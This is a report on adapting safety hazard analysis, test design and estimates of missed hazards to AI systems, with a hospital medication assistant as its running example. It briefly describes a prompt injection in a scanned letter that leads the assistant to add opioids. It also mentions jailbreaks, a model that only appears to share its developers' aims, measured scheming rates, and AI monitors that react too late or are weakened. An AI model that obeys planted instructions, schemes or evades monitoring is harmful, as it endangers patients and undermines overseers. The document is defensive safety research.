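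The team concluded that STPA's steps carry over to AI with some adaptations, which they set out in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They report that PHASE helps analysts find hazards that build up from several small problems, recognize social causes of harm, trace each harm to someone who can prevent it, and keep watching for new hazards. The process ends with a list of safety requirements, and writing tests for them would be the next step.

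In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), Barrett, Bruvere and three colleagues on a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact went through each part of a control loop: the people in charge, their beliefs about the system, the system itself, the channels for commands and feedback, and delays. For each part, their table lists ways to lose control and the characteristics of AI that contribute, such as its ability to process information much faster than human overseers can. Analysts can use the table as prompts in the last step of STPA, much as they would use HAZOP's guide words.

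They demonstrated the table on one example, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They derived no tests and write that no hazard analysis technique is guaranteed to find every hazard. The table covers only people controlling a process that contains AI. It leaves out interactions among several AI agents, AI systems that control other AI systems, and AI that modifies its own training. These exclusions matter for frontier AI, as in Mylius's example, where AI models monitor another AI model.

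In the most recent of the three, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Aurelio Carlucci and three colleagues used public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI company might deploy a coding agent internally. They then applied three methods to the reconstructed deployment.

The first was STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which checks an early description of a system for missing responsibilities and feedback. It produced about 50 findings. For example, the public documents describe a power to pause or restrict deployment but don't specify who holds it. They identify someone who can expand a deployment, but nobody who can reduce one. These are gaps in what companies publish, and a company may have assigned the responsibilities internally.

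Carlucci and his colleagues used STPA to identify six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do. One cause of this hazard is that the safety team stops the agent too late because approval takes too long. Mylius also identified a late shutdown, but the agreement is weak evidence that the scenario is especially important, because Carlucci and his colleagues cite Mylius's paper and thank him for comments. One of them also worked on Barrett's table. They acknowledge that different analysts using the same documents would plausibly produce different hazards.

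The last method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), looks for ways that ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm even though nothing has failed. It suggested four patterns:

- Several safeguards gradually loosen together under the same pressure to work faster.
- A new model arrives before anyone has adjusted the monitors to it.
- Code written by the agent becomes the standard for judging its later code.
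- Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code, and so judge the code less independently.

A tester could turn the last pattern into trials. For example, the hospital could show nurses overdoses with and without the assistant's explanation and compare how many they catch. Gradual loosening takes months, which is too long for a trial, so the hospital would have to monitor it instead, for instance by counting exceptions to the dose limits. Carlucci and his colleagues recommend similar measures for AI companies, including the number and age of exceptions and the time between an alert and a response. They ran no tests, and they stress that they have not confirmed any of these patterns in practice.

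### Hazards of a system that can do almost anything

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that the risks of general-purpose models are intractable to evaluate without defined operating conditions, because the models have so many possible applications. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from self-driving cars. An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system should work properly, such as the types of road and weather. Analysts then look for hazards within and at the edges of those conditions.

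The hospital can write such a description because it knows its patients, drugs and staff. This is harder for the developer of the underlying model, whose users also include lawyers, students and criminals. Mylius and Carlucci et al. made the problem manageable by analyzing one internal use, but a hazard list for an internal coding agent won't cover the same model once the public can use it. Khlaaf also objects to general catalogs of AI harms, because they do not show how each harm applies to a particular system, how likely it is or how to look for it.

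*Clear, Compelling Arguments* says it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier safety case should include, and asks who should decide. Its example covers two events, a model that only appears to share its developers' aims and a model that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from existing research rather than tests of a particular model, so the example illustrates the form of an argument but does not show that any model is safe.

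According to the paper, AI developers are well placed to keep hazard logs because they already publish evaluations and reports on their models' risks. However, those publications mainly describe the tests that developers ran, and a hazard log must also list hazards that nobody has tested for.

One of its examples shows why developers should set the acceptable failure rate in advance. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, presented a training method that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The paper suggests that the developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. The hazard-driven criterion would require the developer to decide whether 1% was acceptable before seeing that result.

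### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

| Type of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known and verified | 170 (81%) | Fixed prompts that try to get harmful answers |
| Anticipated but poorly understood | 33 (16%) | Automatic searches for new ways around a model's safeguards |
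| Documented elsewhere but neglected in safety testing | 5 (2%) | Situations unlike the model's training data |
| Wholly unforeseen | 2 (1%) | Herding behavior that appears when models interact |

The imbalance is partly unavoidable, because nobody can write a fixed test for an unforeseen risk. The few benchmarks that reveal unforeseen behavior search for it, for example by having language models write new tests. The numbers are counts of benchmarks, so they don't measure how thoroughly the 170 test the risks they address.

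Four in five benchmarks therefore already work from known risks, as the hazard-driven criterion requires. But few record the other information the criterion needs. Yu and colleagues want every benchmark to state which risks it covers and which it leaves out, but they found only 72 (34%) that do so explicitly. They also found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass and fail rates. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinction. Without some measure of severity, a team has little basis for accepting a 1% failure rate for one hazard and insisting on 0.01% for another.

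Yu and colleagues also show how to estimate users' exposure to each risk. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| Category | Requests not refused | Share of real queries | Estimated exposure |
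|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 query in 91,000 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1 in 650 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 1 in 110 |

The last two estimates differ from the published ones, 1.15% for violence and 0.12% for sexual content, apparently because Yu and colleagues swapped the two categories' shares of real queries when multiplying. The correction changes which category has the highest exposure, but their main point still holds. The model failed to refuse sexual requests about seven times as often as self-harm requests, yet the estimated exposure for sexual content is about 800 times as high.

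The hospital's limit of one failure in 50,000 orders comes from the same kind of multiplication. Exposure still can't replace severity, since one harmful answer to a suicidal person may matter more than many unwanted sexual answers.

### What developers' safety frameworks promise

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries. A score of 0% means a framework does not mention a practice, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

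Three of the criteria correspond closely to parts of a hazard-driven rule:

| Criterion | What it would contribute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justify each excluded risk | Reasons that outsiders can dispute | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% |
| Use open-ended red teaming to find unknown risks | A search beyond the existing list | All 12 scored between 0% and 10% |
| Define how much risk is acceptable | A limit for tests to meet | All 12 scored below 25% |

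In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Amazon and G42 indicate that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says that it may test for "emerging risks". However, no company describes a process intended to find new categories of risk, or commits to adding its red teams' findings to its models of how harm could occur.

OpenAI and Meta publish conditions that a risk must meet for inclusion, such as being plausible and severe, but do not explain why the excluded risks fail them. Cohere explains that it excludes nuclear risks, radiological risks and AI that copies itself because it considers the research on whether these capabilities will arise and cause harm too immature. Cohere still scored no more than 10% on this criterion, so the scorers apparently judged the quality of the reason as well as its presence. Immature research is a poor reason to leave a hazard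 off a list, because it means nobody knows how likely the hazard is.

The low scores show that companies have promised little in these documents, though they may do more in practice. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because it did not commit to the practice in its framework. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of that framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

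Stelling and colleagues also have a stake in the standard they used. They worked at SaferAI, an organization that promotes AI risk management, and took their criteria from a proposal by their co-author Siméon Campos. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. Companies that have signed the EU code of practice must now include open-ended testing in their evaluations, which is more than any of the 12 frameworks promised.

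### AILuminate, a benchmark organized by hazard

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks for the AI industry, runs a public one that comes close to meeting the hazard-driven criterion. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how this benchmark tests chatbots in 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, privacy, and specialized advice on subjects such as health.

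An MLCommons working group chose the categories by consensus. Anyone could join, though most members were researchers and engineers. The paper's many contributors include employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA, as well as academics and nonprofit staff. This breadth reduces the risk that one developer will drop an inconvenient category, but a group that decides by consensus may leave out hazards its members disagree about.

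For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. It doesn't give the number in each category, but each set averages 1,000 prompts per category. Specialized AI models judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and people check a small proportion of the judgments.

The result is a grade instead of a pass:

| Grade | Answers that break the rules |
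|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many as a reference system |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Very Good | Less than half as many |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of answers |

Four of the five grades depend on how well a reference system did. If the reference system breaks the rules in 240 of the 12,000 answers, a chatbot with 350 violations is graded Good. If MLCommons switched to a reference system with 120 violations, the same chatbot would be graded only Fair, although it had not become more dangerous. The hazard-driven criterion requires an acceptable rate that reflects the possible harm, and another system's performance does not provide one.

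Only the top grade has a fixed limit, which allows at most 11 violations in 12,000 prompts. If the prompts were a random sample of the requests that matter, a tester would need to see six or fewer violations to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. Showing this for a single category would take about 3,000 prompts without a violation, three times the average number per category. Showing it for all 12 categories jointly would take about 5,500 such prompts in each, or 66,000 in total.

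At such low rates, mistakes by the judging models also matter. If they wrongly flagged one safe answer in 100, a perfect chatbot would receive about 120 violations, ten times the limit. MLCommons warns in its FAQ on a related benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that the error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

When MLCommons published its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system had reached Excellent on either the ordinary benchmark or the jailbreak benchmark. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that several frontier models were rated Good or Very Good under normal use, but every model tested was less safe under jailbreaks. MLCommons reports that none of 39 models did as well under attack as in the ordinary test. Both tests used the same hazard categories, so a good grade in a category gives little information about causes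 that the prompts left out.

AILuminate also tests only single answers to single prompts, so it does not cover harm that develops over a long conversation or the actions of agents. A good grade for health advice would therefore be almost no evidence of how often the hospital's assistant drafts an overdose. Ghosh and colleagues warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety, and that the results apply only to particular hazard categories and uses.

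### How far anyone has gone from a list to a stopping rule

| | Hazards | Causes | Tests | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* | 18, assumed from earlier work | Four scenarios | None | None |
| Rismani and colleagues | Identified for three systems | Identified with STPA | Ends with safety requirements | None |
| Barrett and colleagues | One worked example | A table of prompts | None | None |
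| *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* | 8 | Types of loss scenario and four patterns | None | None |
| AILuminate | 12 categories | Ordinary prompts, and jailbreaks in a separate benchmark | 12,000 official prompts per language | Grades, only one with a fixed limit |

None of these projects completed every step. The STPA analyses explain how a hazard could arise but do not test whether the safeguards work. AILuminate runs thousands of tests, but it starts from broad categories of harmful content without analyzing how each could arise in a particular system. Järviniemi and colleagues tested frontier models on a specific causal scenario, but they based it on the UK AI Security Institute's incident, which had already happened.

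The missing step is to choose an acceptable failure rate for each scenario before testing begins. This requires no new technique, and AILuminate's 0.1% goal shows that a large group can agree on a number. But developers would have to state publicly how often a safeguard may fail, and the frameworks' low scores on acceptable risk suggest that they are reluctant to do so.

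## Estimating the missing hazards from independent lists

A developer that sets an acceptable failure rate for every scenario on its hazard list still doesn't know how many scenarios the list leaves out. If two teams search for hazards separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of that number. The method is called capture-recapture, and biologists developed it to count animals.

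### How the overlap gives a total

A biologist catches 20 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 30 fish includes 15 with marks. Half of the second catch is marked, so the 20 marked fish are probably about half of the lake's population, which makes 40. For hazards, the first team's list does the marking and the second team's list is the later catch. The formula is

N = N1 × N2 / N12,

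where N1 and N2 are the lengths of the two lists and N12 is the number of hazards on both. Lists of 20 and 30 that share 15 give 20 × 30 / 15 = 40. Together they contain 35 different hazards, so about five are missing from both.

The second team found 15 of the 20 hazards on the first list, or three quarters. It also found 15 hazards that the first team had missed. If those 15 are also three quarters of what the first team missed, the first team should have missed 20 in total, which leaves five that neither team found. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find.

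In the comparison of STPA and FMEA on a collision-avoidance system, the STPA list had 22 hazards and the FMEA list had 19, counted at STPA's level of detail. The lists shared 11, so the formula gives an estimated total of 38. The two researchers found 30 between them, so about eight would be missing from both lists. STPA found 73% of the known hazards, but that would be only 58% of the estimated total.

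### Two contractors and one British defense project

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) applied the formula to a real project. The UK Ministry of Defence was paying two contractors to develop competing designs for equipment to be fitted to a land vehicle. Each contractor kept its own hazard log. An independent safety auditor compared the logs midway through this phase of the project, and a different auditor compared them at the end without seeing the first auditor's results.

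| | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Share of the estimated total on each list | 67% and 49% | 85% and 87% |

The estimated number of hazards missing from both lists fell from about 11 to about one. Caseley and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because the analyses had matured. But the number of different hazards also fell by ten, and the second auditor may have been more willing to treat two entries as the same hazard. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

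The midway figures exclude hazards from extra features that the ministry later abandoned. With those hazards included, the lists had 46 and 40 hazards but still shared only 22. The contractors had apparently recorded eight hazards for the extra features, one on one list and seven on the other. Including those eight raised the estimated total from 67.5 to 83.6.

The contractors were well matched, which makes the comparison fair. They spent 344 and 350 hours on tasks related to hazard identification, and a ministry assessor judged their main safety engineers competent. They worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. These similarities make the lists less independent, so the true total may be higher than the estimate. However, their designs differed, and a hazard that exists in only one design reduces the overlap,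 which raises the estimate.

The contractors agreed on severity for only 23 of the 35 shared hazards. They differed by one level on seven hazards, by two levels on three, and by three levels on two. For each of those last two, one contractor rated the hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. Most of the differences had a reasonable explanation, such as more toxic materials in one design. Even so, two teams with the same list could set very different acceptable failure rates for the same hazard.

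The hazards that appeared on only one list were useful regardless of the estimate. For example, one contractor had listed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation. At the end of the phase, the ministry told the winning contractor about some of the hazards it may have missed.

### When two entries describe the same hazard

The formula depends on someone deciding which entries match. One contractor wrote "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level". These may be the same hazard, or the second could also mean that an enemy might hear the vehicle. Matching was harder where one contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals, while the other wrote only "human error". An auditor could count that as three shared hazards, one or none.

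Decisions about which hazards match have a large effect on the estimate. If the first auditor had matched five more hazards, the estimated total would have been 55, with four missing from both lists. With five fewer matches, it would have been 87, with 26 missing from both.

Biologists have the same difficulty when they identify animals from photographs or DNA. In *Maximum likelihood estimation for model Mt,α for capture-recapture data with misidentification*, Vale, Fewster and colleagues simulated eight surveys of 400 animals, with a 40% chance of seeing each animal in each survey. When 3% of the identifications were wrong and the analysis ignored this, the population estimate was 10% too high. The errors made one animal look like two, just as an auditor counts one hazard twice after failing to recognize it in different words.

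Entries that aren't real hazards also inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, a 2026 paper on tracing links within a computer-checked proof, points out that if one list is complete and correct, the formula gives the true total divided by the share of the other list's entries that are real. For example, if the complete list has 40 hazards and only 24 of the other list's 30 entries are real, the formula gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 instead of 40. The hospital should therefore have pharmacists discard invalid entries before two people match the lists separately. If their totals differ widely, the hospital should report both.

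### Easy hazards make a short list look complete

The most serious error comes from hazards that differ in how easy they are to find. Imagine that the hospital's assistant has 40 hazards. Each of two analysts has a 90% chance of finding any of the 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 20 hard ones. Here are the numbers to expect on average:

| | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Total |
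|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| On each list | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| On both lists | 16.2 | 0.2 | 16.4 |
| On at least one list | 19.8 | 3.8 | 23.6 |

The formula gives 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24.4 hazards in total. The hospital would conclude that its combined list of 23.6 hazards was 97% complete, when it contains 59% of the actual hazards. Nearly all of the 16 missing hazards are hard ones.

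The analysts in this example work independently, so keeping them apart doesn't prevent the error. If p is the chance that each analyst finds a particular hazard, the estimate is roughly the true total multiplied by (average of p)² / (average of p²). When p varies between hazards, the average of p² is larger than (average of p)², so the estimate is too low. Here the fraction is 0.25 / 0.41, so the estimate is about 61% of the true total.

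The error reverses if the analysts have different strengths. If the second analyst finds the hazards that are hard for the first with probability 0.9 and the easy ones with probability 0.1, each list still has 20 hazards, but they share only 3.6, so the estimate is 111. The combined list contains 36.4 of the 40 hazards, or 91%, but the estimate makes it look only a third complete. A pharmacist and a software engineer might come closer to this case than two pharmacists would. The hospital should choose people with different strengths because they find more hazards, even though this makes the estimate worse.

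Sorting the hazards by difficulty would remove the error in the first example. The easy hazards give 18 × 18 / 16.2 = 20, and the hard ones give 2 × 2 / 0.2 = 20. But nobody knows in advance which hazards are hard, and about 82% of the time the two analysts would have no hard hazard in common, so the formula would divide by zero.

### What software inspections show about accuracy

Hazard analysts rarely know how many hazards exist, but software researchers can test their estimates on documents with a known number of defects. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used data from software professionals at NASA who had read requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. They grouped the readers into every possible team of two or more and compared the estimated number of defects with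 the known number.

With two inspectors, the simple formula's median estimate was 45% too low. With three, the median estimate from the version for larger teams was 34% too low. None of the six estimators tested was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, the recommended estimator is the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Some of the alternatives were occasionally far off, and one gave 15 times the true number of defects with three inspectors.

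Briand and colleagues also tried to correct the estimates by scaling them up based on how far off the estimates for other documents had been. This removed most of the average error, but it roughly tripled the variance when the simple formula was used with two inspectors. On individual documents, estimates that had been far too low often stayed too low, and those that had been nearly right became too high.

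El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They simulated 1,000 inspections under each of 48 sets of conditions, always with 30 defects. They recommend a variant by the statistician Douglas Chapman,

N = (N1 + 1) × (N2 + 1) / (N12 + 1) − 1,

which gives an answer even when the lists have nothing in common. The answer can still be very wrong. When both inspectors were weak and every defect was hard to find, the simple formula failed in 971 of the 1,000 runs, and Chapman's median estimate was 93% too low.

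El-Emam and Laitenberger argue that an inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision about whether to inspect again. If a team has found only a third of the defects, even a poor estimate may show that it needs to continue. Chapman's variant usually led to better decisions than never inspecting again, which they describe as the normal practice.

However, one of their cases resembles the hospital's hard hazards. Two able inspectors examined a document with 10 easy defects and 20 hard ones. They found about 41% of the defects on average, which was below the target of 57%, so they should have inspected it again. Chapman's variant led to the decision to reinspect in only 1.9% of the runs. The variant is therefore least reliable when an incomplete list looks complete.

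Other research supports caution. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) found that real inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, which makes its estimates too low. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) studied requirements documents from a student project and found estimates that were too low after one inspection and too high after two. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) concluded that the field still needed experience of using the method in practice.

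Inspectors look for defects in a document in front of them, while hazard analysts have to imagine situations nobody has written down. Hazards probably vary even more than defects in how hard they are to find, so the formula may be less accurate for them. The hospital can still use it as a warning to keep searching when two valid, carefully matched lists share few hazards, since the worst outcome is some wasted time. It should not treat the estimate as permission to stop when the lists share many.

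### Teams that share training or a language model

Two teams that work separately can still find the same hazards because they took the same course or used the same taxonomy. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (Chun, 2006) proposes a method that uses the correlations among several inspectors and outperformed traditional methods in a numerical analysis. With only two lists, the hospital can't measure their dependence this way and has to assume a value.

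Statisticians can express dependence as an odds ratio, which is the number of hazards both teams found times the number neither found, divided by the product of the number only the first team found and the number only the second team found. The ratio is 1 when the teams work independently and all hazards are equally hard to find. In the example with easy and hard hazards, it is about 21. The hospital can't calculate the ratio from two lists, because it would need to know how many hazards neither team found, which is the number it is trying to estimate.

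The hospital can instead try several values. At the end of the British project, 35 hazards were on both lists, five only on the first and six only on the second. The number missing from both is 5 × 6 / 35, multiplied by the odds ratio:

| Assumed odds ratio | Missing from both lists | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 98% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 91% |
| 21 | 18 | 72% |

The data fit all three rows equally well, so the claim that the contractors found 98% of the hazards depends mostly on how independent we assume they were.

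If both teams use the same language model, their lists could be strongly dependent. Suppose a system has 60 hazards and the model suggests the same 25 to both teams. Each team then has a 20% chance of independently finding each of the other 35. On average, each list has 32 hazards and the two lists share 26.4, which gives an estimated total of 38.8. The combined list averages 37.6 hazards, so it appears 97% complete when it contains only 63% of the 60 hazards.

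If the teams record where each entry came from, they can leave the model's suggestions out of the calculation. Each team found seven hazards by itself, and 1.4 were on both lists, so the formula gives 7 × 7 / 1.4 = 35. Adding the model's 25 gives the correct total of 60. In practice the result would be very uncertain, because the teams would share none of these hazards about a quarter of the time. The method also requires the teams to finish their own lists before they see the model's. Using two different models may help less than it seems to, because the models probably learned from much of the same text.

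No calculation can account for a hazard that neither team could have found, such as the double-strength syrup if neither considered suppliers. Ten more hazards of that kind would not change the length of either list or the overlap, so the estimate would stay the same. At best, the formula estimates how many hazards these teams could have found with these methods.

### Estimating unseen failure types from tests

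A related method uses test results instead of hazard lists. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed it while working to break the Enigma code during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is

f1 / n,

where n is the number of observations and f1 is the number of types that have appeared exactly once.

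For example, the hospital might run 20,000 ordinary orders through the assistant and find 200 failures. Pharmacists sort the failures into 30 types, eight of which occurred only once. The chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 8 / 200, or 4%. The chance that the next order produces a new type of failure is about 8 / 20,000, or one in 2,500.

This works because a failure whose type occurred only once would have been new if we had seen the other 199 first. Eight of the 200 failures were the only one of their type, so if the next failure comes from the same source, its type should have about a 4% chance of being new.

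The method does not assume that all types are equally common, which is its main advantage over the simple capture-recapture formula. But it estimates a probability, not a number of types. The 4% could come from one unseen type or from hundreds of very rare ones, and any of them could be fatal.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a guarantee for this estimate that holds when observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which uses the estimate to decide when to stop rerunning an algorithm that groups data, warns that a rule based on the estimate alone may stop too early. For example, if the hospital's first ten failures are of three types, each seen at least twice,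 the estimate is zero, but a fourth type that accounts for 10% of failures would have a 35% chance of being absent from those ten.

Repeated tests can also make the estimate too low. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) analyzes a sequence in which each item appears several times in a row. If the hospital's testers confirm every failure by running the same order two or three times, almost no type will have occurred exactly once, and the estimate will be close to zero. But if the observations come in groups of repeats that average 2.5 each, and the next group is usually a new type, the true chance that the next observation is new is about 40%. The testers should count each order once, however many times they run it.

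The hospital also has to sort failures into types consistently. If it labels them all "wrong order", there is only one type and the estimate is zero. If it treats each patient's failure as a separate type, every type has occurred once and the estimate is 100%. The hospital has to restart the count when the vendor updates the model, as it does with the trials on listed scenarios.

### Why an adaptive adversary breaks the estimate

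The Good-Turing estimate applies when the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Random samples of ordinary orders can meet that condition, as long as patients and doctors behave much as they did during the tests. The estimate does not apply to an attacker, who chooses prompts deliberately and can use each failed attempt to choose the next one.

A hidden instruction in a scanned letter could make the assistant add opioids to an order. If no such letter appears among the 20,000 ordinary orders, it adds nothing to the estimate of one new failure type in 2,500 orders. An attacker who discovers that the instruction works can send it every day. If the hospital blocks that wording, the attacker can look for another that works. The chance that the next successful attack is of a new type could be close to 100%, because the attacker avoids the types the hospital has already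 fixed.

Hiring people to attack the assistant doesn't restore the guarantee, because their attempts build on one another and so aren't independent. The attempts also depend on what those people know and how long they have. At best, the share of attack types seen only once roughly indicates whether the same people would find more with the same methods. A new attacker with a better language model could still find many more soon afterwards.

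## How an outside auditor can check a hazard list

An outside auditor can look directly for hazards that every team has missed, such as the double-strength syrup. The auditor can compare the hazard list with the system in use and with past incidents, and ask how the developer made the list. The US nuclear regulator has a guide to this kind of review, and reviewers of frontier AI have been doing related work since 2025.

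### The nuclear regulator's guide for reviewers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies partly on applicants' own safety analyses when it licenses reactors. In 2011, its office for new reactors had no explicit guidance for reviewing a hazard analysis of a digital safety system, so it asked the agency's researchers for help. The researchers found many guides to carrying out a hazard analysis but few criteria for judging the result. They wrote Research Information Letter 1101 (RIL-1101), *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems*. The final version is dated February 13, 2015, according to the NRC's *Research Information Letters* page.

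RIL-1101 is mostly about "contributory hazards", which are causes that can weaken a safety function. It concentrates on causes in how people engineer a system, such as a vague requirement or an analyst without the right training. Each contributory hazard has a hazard space, which is all the combinations of conditions in a scenario that could weaken the safety function. RIL-1101 pairs each contributory hazard with conditions that would shrink this space, and reviewers can turn those conditions into criteria for a particular reactor.

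In the hospital, one contributory hazard might be that nobody on the analysis team knows how the pharmacy buys drugs. The hazard space then includes every change of supplier, strength or packaging that could turn a correct order into a wrong dose. Adding a pharmacy buyer to the team would shrink that space. An auditor can notice that the team has no buyer without thinking of the double-strength syrup, which is the main advantage of examining how people made a list as well as what is on it.

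Many of the questions in RIL-1101 are about the organization. Does it reward meeting deadlines at the expense of safety? Do managers fill review groups with people who will agree? Does dissent count against someone in a performance review? RIL-1101 also calls for the people who validate an analysis to be competent and to have a different background from those who wrote it. It warns that experience with FMEA for random hardware failures may not be enough.

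The appendices contain checklists of hazard sources, including one borrowed from semiconductor manufacturing, and examples of plant operating modes. The hospital's modes might include night staffing, a network outage and the first hour after one. An analysis that considers only a normal weekday could miss the moment when the network returns and the cabinet receives 40 delayed orders at once.

RIL-1101 leaves out the probability and severity of hazards, so an auditor can't use it to judge which failure rates are acceptable. It also treats a plant's operators as part of the digital system's environment. The hospital's auditor would have to give the nurse much more attention than RIL-1101 gives operators, because the nurse is the last protection against an overdose.

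An NRC memo sent with RIL-1101 recommended using it to add hazard analysis to the review standard for the mPower small reactor. Seven years later, in *Hazard Analysis*, Rebstock (2022) looked for other guidance on reviewing hazard analyses and found very little. He judged RIL-1101 an adequate starting point and recommended that the NRC write guidance for specific methods, since STPA was becoming dominant for complex digital systems.

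Rebstock also writes that a reviewer can show that a statement in a hazard analysis is wrong, but can hardly prove that nothing is missing. He concludes that the analysts' training and skill matter most, and that reviewers need training too. This is sensible, but qualifications are an imperfect guide to skill. In the use-case experiments, students found more exceptional events than professionals did, so an auditor should examine samples of the analysts' work as well as their résumés.

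### One entry from RIL-1101 worked through

Entry H-0-11 concerns a control action that does not work as it should. To shrink its hazard space, the applicant must analyze each required control action for ways it could lead to the hazard. RIL-1101 lists ten such ways, and the table applies them to one action in the hospital, the "hold" that the dose check sends to the dispensing cabinet.

| Way the action can go wrong | Example for the hold |
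|---|---|
| Missing | The network drops the message, and the cabinet releases an overdose (H-1) |
| Present when not needed | The check holds a correct antibiotic for a patient with sepsis (H-2) |
| Wrong change of state | A nurse corrects a spelling mistake, and the order changes from "held" to "approved" (H-1) |
| Wrong value | The check calculates the limit from a weight that is a year out of date (H-1) |
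| Wrong time or order | The hold arrives after the cabinet has released the drug (H-1) |
| Too long | The hold remains after the doctor has corrected the dose (H-2) |
| Too short | A restart at midnight clears the hold before anyone has read it (H-1) |
| Intermittent | The connection keeps failing, and the cabinet releases the drug during a gap (H-1) |
| Interferes with another action | The check sends one hold thousands of times and blocks an urgent order (H-2) |
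| Byzantine (different recipients get conflicting information) | The nurse's screen shows "held", but the cabinet receives an approval (H-1) |

Several of these are special cases of STPA's four categories. A hold that disappears at midnight, for instance, falls under "stopped too soon". The longer list is still useful because its entries lead to different tests. For example, a tester who watches only the nurse's screen won't notice that the cabinet has received a different message.

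### Comparing the control structure with the deployed system

If a connection is missing from STPA's control diagram, the analysis will probably also miss the hazards involving that connection. RIL-1101 calls for independent verification that the recorded parts and their dependencies match the actual system. It also calls for independent audits of how people work in practice, which can differ from the written procedure.

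Suppose the hospital's diagram shows every order passing through the dose check, but pharmacists on the night shift use a tablet app that sends orders straight to the cabinet. An auditor could sample 300 orders at random and find that all of them went through the check, but up to 1% of orders, or ten a day, could still be bypassing it. The auditor would do better to have a computer compare the cabinet's complete log with the dose check's and list every order that appears only in the cabinet's.

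In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for requests related to biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Testing the contractors' route with one request that the filters should have blocked would probably have exposed the gap. Tests on the public product would have missed it, however many were run. An auditor should therefore test every route into a system before running many tests on one of them.

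For this check, the auditor needs access to the live system's logs, settings and permissions, and to the people who use the system. If the auditor lacked it, a developer could pass by showing a neat diagram and a demonstration copy with every safeguard turned on.

### Looking for missing unsafe control actions

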